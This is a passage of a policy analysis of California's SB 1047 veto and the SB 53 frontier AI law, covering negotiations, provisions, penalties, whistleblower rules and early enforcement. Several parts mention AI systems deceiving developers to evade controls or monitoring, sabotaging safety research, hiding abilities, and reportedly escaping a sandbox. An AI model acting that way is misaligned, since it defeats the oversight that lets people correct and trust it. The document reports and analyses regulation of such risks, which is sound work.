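Newsom's public remarks suggest a simpler policy reason, his fear that California would lose its lead in AI. In September he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that signing "the wrong bills" over a few years could badly hurt the state's competitiveness. He had vetoed a bill on driverless trucks in 2023. Adam Kovacevich, who leads the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Pluribus News that Newsom would veto SB 1047 because the governor saw technology as the crown jewel of the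 state's economy.

The governor also had reason to worry about the state budget. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, said that technology causes the largest swings in California's income tax revenue and that Newsom is "quite risk-averse". Thad Kousser, the political scientist, suggested to KQED that officials who could not judge the bill's effects may have thought a veto was safer. Given these concerns, Newsom might have vetoed the bill even if no donor had called him.

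It is unclear whether the economic fear was justified. TheZvi points out that when the bill's chances on Polymarket, a betting site, fell from 46 to 20 per cent on 17 September, the shares of the large AI companies barely moved. They did not move much after the veto either. Investors in Nvidia apparently did not expect the bill to slow the industry down. But share prices are weak evidence of how the bill would have affected start-ups and academic researchers, the groups opponents said they were most worried about.

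The argument that Newsom vetoed the bill to please donors and industry is based on his many ties to both. Benioff is godfather to his eldest child, and Google's founders were guests at his wedding. Teri Olle, whose group co-sponsored the bill, blamed the veto on the "deep pocketed tech industry". But Newsom has also signed bills that the industry fought. In 2024 he approved limits on addictive social media feeds for children over the objections of Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, and NetChoice had sued to block a children's privacy law he signed in 2022. Donors could not always count on him, but they may still have had more influence on a bill about AI development, where he already partly agreed with them, than on bills to protect children.

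Fewer facts support the idea that Newsom vetoed the bill with a run for president in mind. The best named source for it is Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener. She said that angering technology donors is "a scary thing" for anyone planning a presidential campaign, but she was describing the incentives of politicians like Newsom, not reporting anything he had told her. Kamala Harris was the Democratic candidate at the time, so Newsom's own chance looked several years away.

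Voters gave the governor little reason to veto the bill. In the poll that both sides helped word, 68 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans supported it. Few voters were likely to remember the bill in a later election, but the investors who had fought it certainly would. The explanation that he vetoed it to help a presidential run therefore depends mostly on donors, and no public evidence distinguishes it from the claim that he was protecting his relationships with them.

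Newsom probably believed that SB 1047 could hurt California's AI industry. Companies, investors and fellow Democrats encouraged that belief throughout the summer, and he had political reasons to listen to them. It is much less likely that he vetoed the bill because it left out small models.

### Why the legislature did not override the veto

SB 1047 had passed the Senate with enough votes to override a veto, but in the Assembly it had fallen six votes short of that threshold. Democrats held 62 Assembly seats, more than enough for an override, but they would have had to win over members who had avoided taking a side in August and ask them to defy a governor of their own party.

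The calendar made an override harder. When a governor vetoes a bill in the autumn of an even-numbered year, legislators have already gone home, and their two-year session ends on 30 November. They would have had to call themselves back to Sacramento before then, according to Capitol Weekly's *Considering vetoed bills in California* (2025). That would have needed the support of the leaders of both chambers, and neither would comment when CalMatters asked about overrides that autumn.

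They also had almost no recent precedent for an override. Micheli (2024), in *Data on California Veto Overrides*, counts only five bills on which the legislature overrode a governor between 1957 and 1979. The legislature last overrode any veto in February 1980, on a single spending item.

Even a nearly unanimous vote would probably not have saved SB 1047. Newsom vetoed Wiener's drug-pricing bill the same month, after it had passed the Assembly 70–0 and the Senate 38–2. The pharmacists' association that sponsored that bill called for an override, but Wiener talked about reintroducing it instead. Juan Alanis, a Republican assemblyman, told CalMatters that legislators might be able to override a governor only so many times and should save overrides for the most important issues, such as public safety. The sponsors of SB 1047 considered it a public safety bill, but too few legislators felt strongly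 enough about it to fight Newsom over it. On the day Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener was already saying that he looked forward to working with the governor's experts in the next session.

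## How SB 53 was negotiated

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three experts to study how California should regulate frontier models. They were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley. Wiener based SB 53 on their report, making it harder for Newsom to object again that a bill lacked evidence.

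Supporters of SB 1047 had reason to worry about Li, whose article against that bill had been widely quoted, but her group gave them much of what they needed.

### The working group's report

The group published a draft in March 2025, took comments and released the final version on 17 June. Reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed SB 1047, and Ion Stoica, who had opposed it.

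*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described its approach as "trust but verify". The state would rely on companies' expertise in managing risks, but companies would have to publish what they did, and outsiders would be able to check it. The report did not argue for or against any bill.

The group recommended more openness about training data, safety practices, testing before release and the effects of models in use. It also recommended protection for whistleblowers, a legal safe harbour for outside researchers who test models, a system for reporting harmful incidents, and thresholds that the state could update or replace as the technology changed.

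Bommasani and colleagues also argued against waiting for harm to occur before legislating. They counted simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, and compared AI with tobacco, whose makers had concealed what they knew about lung cancer.

The group also drew evidence from developers' own documents. It quoted OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google had reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. In 2024, opponents had called such harms theoretical. That was harder to argue once developers themselves were publishing warnings, though these were based on tests, not actual attacks.

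### A small bill and a fight in Congress

SB 53 was a modest bill while the group worked. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes the early version as largely a whistleblower measure. The bill also included provisions for CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The Senate passed it 37–0 in May, with three members not voting. That vote is weak evidence of support for the eventual law, because the bill did not yet require companies to publish safety plans or report incidents.

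In the meantime, President Trump had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, as the Center for AI Safety had feared in 2024. Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill" then came to the US Senate with provisions that would have stopped states from enacting AI regulations. At the start of July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove those provisions.

The vote left California free to regulate frontier models, though the 99 senators behind it did not necessarily want the state to do so. Project Liberty's newsletter *From veto to victory* (2025) reports that the fight united state lawmakers in defence of their authority over AI. The vote also weakened the argument that California should leave the matter to the federal government, which had dropped its own rules without adopting anything comparable.

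### The July expansion

On 9 July, Wiener announced a much larger bill in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. It would require the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, and to report critical safety incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. Wiener said this would put into law what Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised voluntarily. He called the bill "a work in progress" and wrote to several companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, to ask for suggestions.

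The bill became stronger before later changes weakened it. For a hearing on 16 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed amendments that Wiener had accepted. Large developers would need annual audits from 2030. They would have to disclose the thresholds at which they considered a model dangerous, tell the state when a model first reached one, and say whether they could shut their models down. They would also have to warn the authorities within 24 hours if an incident put lives at imminent risk.

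The committee's amendments also lowered the threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, had asked Wiener in a hearing where the figure of 100 came from. His communications director, Erik Mebust, later told the San Francisco Public Press, "We had to pick a number."

One July amendment narrowed the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had used that figure in its own transparency proposal nine days before the hearing.

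### What Wiener gave up

The Assembly Appropriations Committee released SB 53 from its suspense file on 29 August with an amendment that weakened the bill. The bill had undergone dozens more changes by 5 September. The table compares the version after the July hearing with the September text. The last column relies mostly on a July letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations.

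| Provision | July | September | Documented request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None | None found |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million for the heaviest duties | None found; associations opposed thresholds based on company size |
| Changing who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology | Associations objected to the attorney general's power |
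| Published safety plans | "Specific detail" | General approach | Associations |
| Reports on new models | Full results and reasoning | Summaries | Associations |
| Risks from internal use | Published assessments | Confidential summaries to Cal OES | None found for this change |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury | None found |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors and advisers who work on catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | AI companies and associations |
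| False statements | Banned if material | Exempt if reasonable and in good faith | Associations wanted proof of intent |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million | None found |
| Local rules on frontier models | Allowed | Barred | None found |

A match between a letter and an amendment does not prove that the letter caused the change. Mebust said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked to the trade association TechNet. But when the Public Press asked who had requested particular edits, Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his office declined to answer. The Senate released letters to committees but no direct correspondence with Wiener.

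The governor's involvement was probably the most important difference from 2024. Wiener said Newsom's office had not engaged with him on that year's bill. This time he publicly thanked Newsom's administration for "working with us to refine the legislation". Some of the concessions may have been needed to get Newsom's signature, but no public record shows which ones.

The best-explained change is to the whistleblower protections, which no longer covered contractors in the September text. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said AI companies had warned Wiener's team that insiders might reveal trade secrets or use the protections unfairly. Gandhi told San Francisco Public Press for its article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that Encode took those concerns seriously. The trade associations had asked for a smaller change. They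 objected to calling contractors "employees" but suggested a new term that would cover both groups.

Two supporters of the bill, the Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, later regretted this change. According to the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill protected a covered employee who reasonably believed that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The Public Press's conclusion that the law does not protect people who speak up before harm occurs therefore seems too strong. The larger problem is that few people count as covered employees. An engineer on another team, or a contractor who tests models for dangerous abilities, might see the same danger and have no protection under SB 53.

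The change on stolen weights also mattered. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another sponsor, pointed out that a thief could train away the model's safeguards. Reporting a theft to the state is therefore most useful before anyone gets hurt, but the September text no longer required a report at that stage.

The cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million affected only repeated, knowing violations that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. In the July text, the maximum for a first such violation was $1 million. For minor, unknowing violations, it was $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to fix the problem without paying. The September text replaced these tiers with penalties of up to $1 million for any violation, depending on severity. The trade associations then complained that a company could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error.

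They did not get everything else they wanted. They asked for 60 days to correct any violation and more time to investigate incidents, but the bill kept its 15-day reporting deadline and only let developers amend their reports afterwards. They still objected to the internal-use summaries, even though these were now confidential.

### Audits and the working group's other advice

The loss of mandatory audits was the sponsors' biggest defeat. An independent auditor would have checked whether a large developer had followed its own safety protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge compliance. The attorney general would have received a summary. In July, the committee's staff had compared companies that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. The staff knew the auditing industry was immature, but hoped a deadline more than four years away would encourage it to grow.

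The associations did not ask Wiener to remove the audits in their July letter, which responded to an earlier text that had none. Companies or the governor's office may have asked privately, but neither request is documented. Removing the audits changed nothing before 2030, and a later legislature could restore them. But it took much of the verification out of a bill that Wiener presented as "trust but verify".

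In arguing for third-party assessment, the working group focused mostly on outside researchers testing models for risks, because these researchers are numerous, varied and independent of the developers. It had not recommended exactly this kind of audit, in which an auditor does the narrower job of checking a company's conduct against its own written plan. The final version of SB 53 required neither audits nor outside testing. Large developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but the bill does not require them to use any, and it gives independent researchers no safe harbour.

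Several other recommendations survived in some form. Large developers would have to publish their approach to safety and summarise their risk assessments. Incident reporting followed the group's design closely, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from the public. The bill also protected whistleblowers who reported some dangers that broke no other law, as the group had suggested, though the group had wanted broader protection.

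The bill also followed the group's advice to focus on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older technology. It excluded harm from information available elsewhere in substantially similar form.

SB 53 did not require developers to disclose how they acquired their training data. The state also lost the power to update the thresholds quickly, since the Department of Technology could only recommend changes to the legislature.

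On company size, Wiener did roughly the opposite of what the group advised. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against general thresholds based on the developer, because small companies, such as China's DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models. The trade associations quoted this passage against the bill and argued for rules based on a model's risk. They had a point, but their position was also convenient for them, because a test based on risk might have freed some large companies' models from the rules. It would also have been harder to apply than thresholds for computing operations and revenue.

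### What the companies said

Opposition was much smaller than in 2024, when 165 companies and organisations registered against SB 1047, by the Public Press's count. The Assembly committee's September analysis listed nine opponents of SB 53, four of which said they would drop their opposition if Wiener made further changes. It listed more than 50 supporters, including the state's labour federation and the University of California, the preferred home for CalCompute.

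Anthropic's position changed the most. In 2024 it said only that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 likely outweighed its costs. In September 2025 it formally supported SB 53, praising its disclosure rules and criticising the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. Its letter described the internal-use summaries as confidential, which indicates that it was endorsing the weakened version. Anthropic said that it and other companies already followed most of the practices the bill required, but that without a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. The argument is reasonable, and it also served Anthropic's interests, since the law would hold rivals to practices Anthropic already followed.

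OpenAI had openly opposed SB 1047. Its 2025 letter to Newsom did not mention SB 53, according to the news report *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*, but argued that companies meeting federal or European standards should count as complying with state safety rules. SB 53 lets Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, accept compliance with a federal rule at least as strict as its own, but has no such provision for European rules. After the signing, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a path toward "harmonization with the federal government".

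Meta, which had also opposed SB 1047 in 2024, called the new law "a positive step" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). Google, another opponent of SB 1047, took no public position on SB 53.

Andreessen Horowitz remained a critic. Its head of AI policy and its chief legal officer argued that many state AI bills, including California's, risked violating constitutional limits on regulating interstate commerce. After the signing, its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said the law had some thoughtful provisions for start-ups but was wrong to regulate how companies develop AI. He also described talks with Congress about a federal standard as encouraging. The firm had fought to stop a state bill in 2024 and was now also looking for a way to replace state laws.

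The Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress both urged Newsom to veto SB 53, though their members include some of the companies that welcomed or tolerated it. This allowed a company to be polite about the bill in public while its association fought it.

Companies still lobbied, although the debate was quieter. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that they now complained mostly in Wiener's office. They now talked about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws instead of liability and prison for developers.

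The bill itself explains most of the change. SB 53 did not create new liability for harm caused by AI, bar dangerous releases or require a shutdown capability. Most frontier developers, though not Meta, had also signed a European code of practice that required them to write safety frameworks. For the signatories, the main new burden was publishing a version of those frameworks.

### The final votes and the signing

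At the last committee hearing, on 11 September, Diane Dixon, a Republican, asked Wiener how legislators could know the bill would not stifle innovation. He replied that a serious accident would provoke a much harsher reaction, and called SB 53 "very light touch". Dixon voted for the bill on the Assembly floor the next day.

The Assembly passed the bill 59–7, with 11 more votes in favor than it had given SB 1047. The Senate accepted the amendments 29–8 on 13 September. Some senators evidently preferred the smaller May version to the amended bill, but both chambers passed the final version by more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

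Newsom was unlikely to make them use it. He had promised in his 2024 veto message that California would act, and this time his office had taken part in the negotiations. Before signing, he said of the bill, "We worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry."

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), his office called the law a response to the working group's recommendations and a way to fill the gap left by the federal government. Newsom said California could protect its communities while its AI industry continued to thrive. In his signing statement, he added that the state was "pressing the federal government to act on national standards". In a more restrained joint statement, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes said the law "moves us towards"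 the principles in their report.

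## What SB 53 requires and what it leaves out

SB 53 requires the developers of the largest AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, and report certain incidents to the state. It does not prohibit developers from releasing models they have found to be dangerous. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Newsom called it a blueprint for other states.

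### Which models and companies the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the text that Newsom signed, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. A model trained only to design proteins would therefore probably fall outside the law, even if it exceeded the computing threshold and its designs were dangerous.

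The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other substantial changes by the developer. Without that rule, a company could stay under the threshold by moving some of its computing from the first stage of training to later ones.

Under SB 53, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing on it to meet the law's threshold. A company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model with little computing does not qualify. SB 1047 had a separate, lower threshold for fine-tuning, which SB 53 dropped.

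A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are businesses under common control, so a large technology company cannot avoid the heavier duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. But money from investors is not revenue, and a start-up that had raised $5 billion and had few paying customers would have only the lighter duties, even if its model were the most capable in the world.

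LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, counted only two publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and considered only OpenAI large. Other companies may have qualified without outsiders knowing, because SB 53 does not require developers to publish how much computing power they used. The legislature seems to have noticed this problem. Starting in 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company meets them.

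### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Nearly all the duties concern "catastrophic risk", the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

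SB 53 covers less than SB 1047 would have on cyberattacks. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the gang's supervision could take the attack outside SB 53's definition. LawAI points out that this is true however large the attack is. SB 1047 would have counted a model that gave precise instructions for such an attack.

The "single incident" condition may also exclude some serious dangers. LawAI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times. Each incident might fall short of the threshold.

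SB 53 also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

### The published safety framework

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten matters. They include:

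- the thresholds at which it considers a model capable of posing a catastrophic risk, and how it tests for them;
- the protections it applies when a model reaches a threshold, and how it reviews them before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company;
- its use of outside evaluators;
- its security against theft or alteration of unreleased weights;
- its plans for critical safety incidents;
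- its handling of risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The law does not specify how good any of these measures must be. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explained that developers only have to say "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company could comply by publishing a high threshold and weak protections and then following them.

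A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The justification does not need official approval, so a developer can legally drop a commitment it finds inconvenient as long as it discloses the change.

Developers may redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general demand an unredacted safety protocol. SB 53 has no such clause, so the attorney general would have to rely on powers from other laws to get unredacted documents.

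### Reports on new models and internal use

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only give their website, a way to contact them, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document AI companies already tend to publish with a new model. The committee's staff noted that system cards vary widely in detail, so one model can look safer than another only because its developer wrote more about it. SB 53 specifies what developers must include but lets them decide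 how much detail to give.

The duty to publish starts when a developer makes a model available to others. For models it uses only internally, a large developer must instead send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from that use. It must do this every three months unless it notifies Cal OES in writing of another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

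This gives the state some information about models that the public doesn't know about, which no voluntary system card does. The committee's staff thought it particularly important because the most serious risks may appear well before release. But the company summarizes its own work, and SB 53 does not give Cal OES a right to see the underlying tests.

The law also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

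### Incident reports

All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this "results in death or bodily injury";
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury";
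- a frontier model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that demonstrates a material increase in catastrophic risk.

Only the last kind of incident can occur before anyone is harmed. If engineers tested whether a model would disable its monitoring, and it did, the company would not have to report it. If the model did the same thing during ordinary work or in a test of something else, the company would have to report it only if it concluded that the behaviour showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. The company makes that judgement before the state hears about the incident.

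If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The committee's staff gave the example of a company discovering that its model had helped someone develop a biological weapon. A responsible company would call the police anyway, but the text does not clearly require it to. If nobody had used the weapon yet, there might be no harm, and the discovery would then not be a critical safety incident. LawAI also reads the provision narrowly, and thinks that outside cases of deception, the 24-hour rule will mostly apply when some harm has already happened and more is about to follow.

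Members of the public can report incidents too. Cal OES must review the developers' reports and may review the public's. It can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. From 2027, it must also produce an annual summary without names. LawAI notes that Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour after a report.

### Who can blow the whistle

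SB 53 protects two groups of employees in different ways. Under California's general whistleblower statute, any employee who reasonably believes that a developer has broken the law, including SB 53, can report it to the authorities. For example, an engineer in any department could tell the attorney general that the company had ignored its own framework or failed to report an incident.

The second form of protection is for reporting a catastrophic risk, even one that involves no breach of the law. It applies only to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law protects them if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not if they go to a newspaper.

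SB 53 leaves unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee. LawAI suggests that the term might include anyone who works on information security, because stolen model weights can lead to a critical safety incident. Or it might cover only the few people who work on catastrophic risk. The courts may have to decide, and until they do, an employee who wrongly assumes she is covered could lose her job.

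A covered employee has fairly strong rights in court. If she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and to pay her legal fees if she wins. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to each person who makes one, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

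Most of the criticism is about the people whom late amendments removed from the whistleblower protections. The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways, and found that those laws protect contractors and cover any safety hazard. California's health care law is also broader. Whistleblowers in these other industries had been protected for years when they reported dangers that break no law, though Wiener called his provision "a very bold new step" because it covered such dangers.

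Wiener told the Public Press that he thought employees could report a danger before harm occurred, and the text of SB 53 supports him for covered employees. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the danger would cause enough damage to meet the law's threshold, so Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy overstated the test when she said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show this. But she was right that the threshold is high. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would not meet it, while New York's general law protects people who report a danger of significant harm to even one person.

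Encode defended the narrower wording as a way to protect companies' trade secrets. This would be more persuasive if the law protected leaks to the press, but the reports it protects go to officials or stay inside the company, and the state can keep them out of public records. It's hard to see why a contractor who tests models for dangerous abilities would threaten trade secrets by writing to the attorney general when an employee working alongside them would not.

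Commentators also disagree about what happens to a company that retaliates against a whistleblower. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages and predicts long, expensive litigation. LawAI expects that a whistleblower could win damages in a retaliation suit. SB 53 preserves remedies under other state laws, which favours LawAI's reading, but the statute is not clear enough to settle the matter. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a trivial sum for a company with revenue above $500 million.

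SB 53's whistleblower rules fill a gap in California law, though they reach few employees. The state's general whistleblower protections covered only reports of illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are legal. Some critics think SB 53 protects too many people. *More on SB 53*, a blog post, argues that its whistleblower rules have serious side effects and that California's existing protections were already significant.

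### SB 1047 and SB 53 side by side

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Models over 10^26 operations; heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Release ban | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None |
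| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down every copy it controls | None |
| Audits | Outside auditor every year from 2026 | None |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours; increased risk of critical harm is enough | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent; most kinds require actual harm |
| Penalties | Up to 10 per cent of training compute cost, then 30 per cent, if a violation causes harm or imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation, with or without harm; large developers only |
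| Liability | State can seek damages, including punitive damages | No new liability for harm; existing law still applies |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, and contractors and advisers who work on critical risks | All employees for violations; only certain safety staff for dangers that break no law |
| CalCompute | Plan due January 2026, if funded | Plan due January 2027, if funded |

The bills differ most in the safety duty they place on developers. Under SB 1047, a developer could have fully followed its own protocol and still broken the law if the protocol was too weak to count as reasonable care. SB 53 holds developers only to their own frameworks. The legislature found in the preamble that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but the operative text does not require them to take such care.

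SB 53 has nothing to replace SB 1047's release ban or shutdown requirement. If a developer's framework promises not to release a model above some threshold, or describes how the developer would shut one down, the developer must follow it, but the state cannot require it to make such commitments. SB 53 also drops SB 1047's oversight board and its requirement that operators of large computing clusters check their customers.

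On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organisations, and AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029 (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits that state law requires. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) also describes a framework for bodies that can assess AI systems. SB 53 still does not require frontier developers to hire an auditor. The new laws may make it easier to restore the audit requirement later, since one worry in 2025 was that the auditing industry was immature.

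SB 53 kept CalCompute from SB 1047 almost unchanged, perhaps because it cost the companies nothing. CalCompute still depends on the legislature for funding, though if the University of California hosts the cluster, it may accept private donations for it.

### What a violation could cost

Suppose a company spent $150 million on computing to train a model, then skipped a security measure it had promised in its safety plan, and a thief stole the weights as a result. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10 per cent of the computing cost, or $15 million. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million per violation. The gap is wider for models that cost more to train, because SB 53's cap is fixed.

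For a company that barely counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. That may be less than the cost of delaying a release by a few days to finish a safety test.

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 would have been about paperwork violations in which nobody is hurt and nothing is stolen. It allows a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer publishes its protocol late, while SB 1047 would have imposed no percentage penalty for the same lapse. SB 53 is far weaker on disasters, for which SB 1047 would also have let the state seek damages.

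SB 53 sets civil penalties only for large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and their size depends on how severe the violation was. The law does not define where one violation ends and the next begins, so a company that ignored its framework for a year might owe $1 million or many times that.

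### Whether the law changes what companies do

One view of SB 53 is that it only writes into law what the companies were already doing. The legislature partly agreed, finding that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" writing and publishing safety frameworks as an industry best practice. Anthropic had said much the same when it endorsed the bill, and staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had said it even of SB 1047's risk assessments. A company that already published a framework and detailed system cards could comply with most of SB 53 by making minor additions to those documents.

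The other view is that a promise means more once the state can enforce it. In the same finding, the Legislature added that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. LawAI stresses that the duties are now legally binding, so an employee who sees her company break one is protected if she reports it. Before SB 53, an employee who knew that a company had misdescribed its safety work often had no violation of law to report.

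Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will test whether each new model can help people make biological weapons, but the managers skip the test because a rival is about to release a better model. In 2024, they would have risked some bad publicity if anyone found out. Under SB 53, skipping the test breaks the law, and telling the public that it took place would probably be a second violation.

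A company that no longer wants to keep a promise can legally remove it from its framework first and publish its reasons within 30 days. Companies also have a reason to avoid specific promises from the start, because a commitment to "appropriate external testing" is much harder to violate than one that names the tests and the testers. SB 53 penalizes broken commitments but sets no minimum for what companies must promise, so it may reward those that promise least. Customers, journalists and rivals can press companies for stronger commitments by comparing the published frameworks, though it is uncertain how many will read them closely enough to notice vague wording.

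The first view is mostly right about safety work. As written, SB 53 requires little of a careful developer beyond the confidential summaries, incident reports and whistleblower procedures. It requires more of a developer that had published nothing or that wants to abandon a commitment unnoticed. Neither kind of company has to reach a particular level of safety, but a large one can now be fined for claiming a level it has not reached.

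## How SB 53 has worked since January 2026

The public can see only part of what SB 53 produced in its first eleven months. Safety frameworks and reports on new models are public, but incident reports go to Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that telling the state about an incident does not mean telling the public. The first annual summary of incident reports, which will leave out companies' names, is due on 1 January 2027. Until then, the public cannot tell how many incidents, if any, developers have reported.

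At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Some evidence suggests that companies weakened their promises around this time. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned for SB 1047, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers. Some of these changes may have come before SB 53 took effect, but the law would have allowed all of them as long as each company published its new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

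### The first accusation

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In its system card, OpenAI explained why the model did not need certain extra safeguards. That explanation led to the first prominent accusation that a company had broken SB 53.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. For models with that rating, the framework called for safeguards against an AI that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

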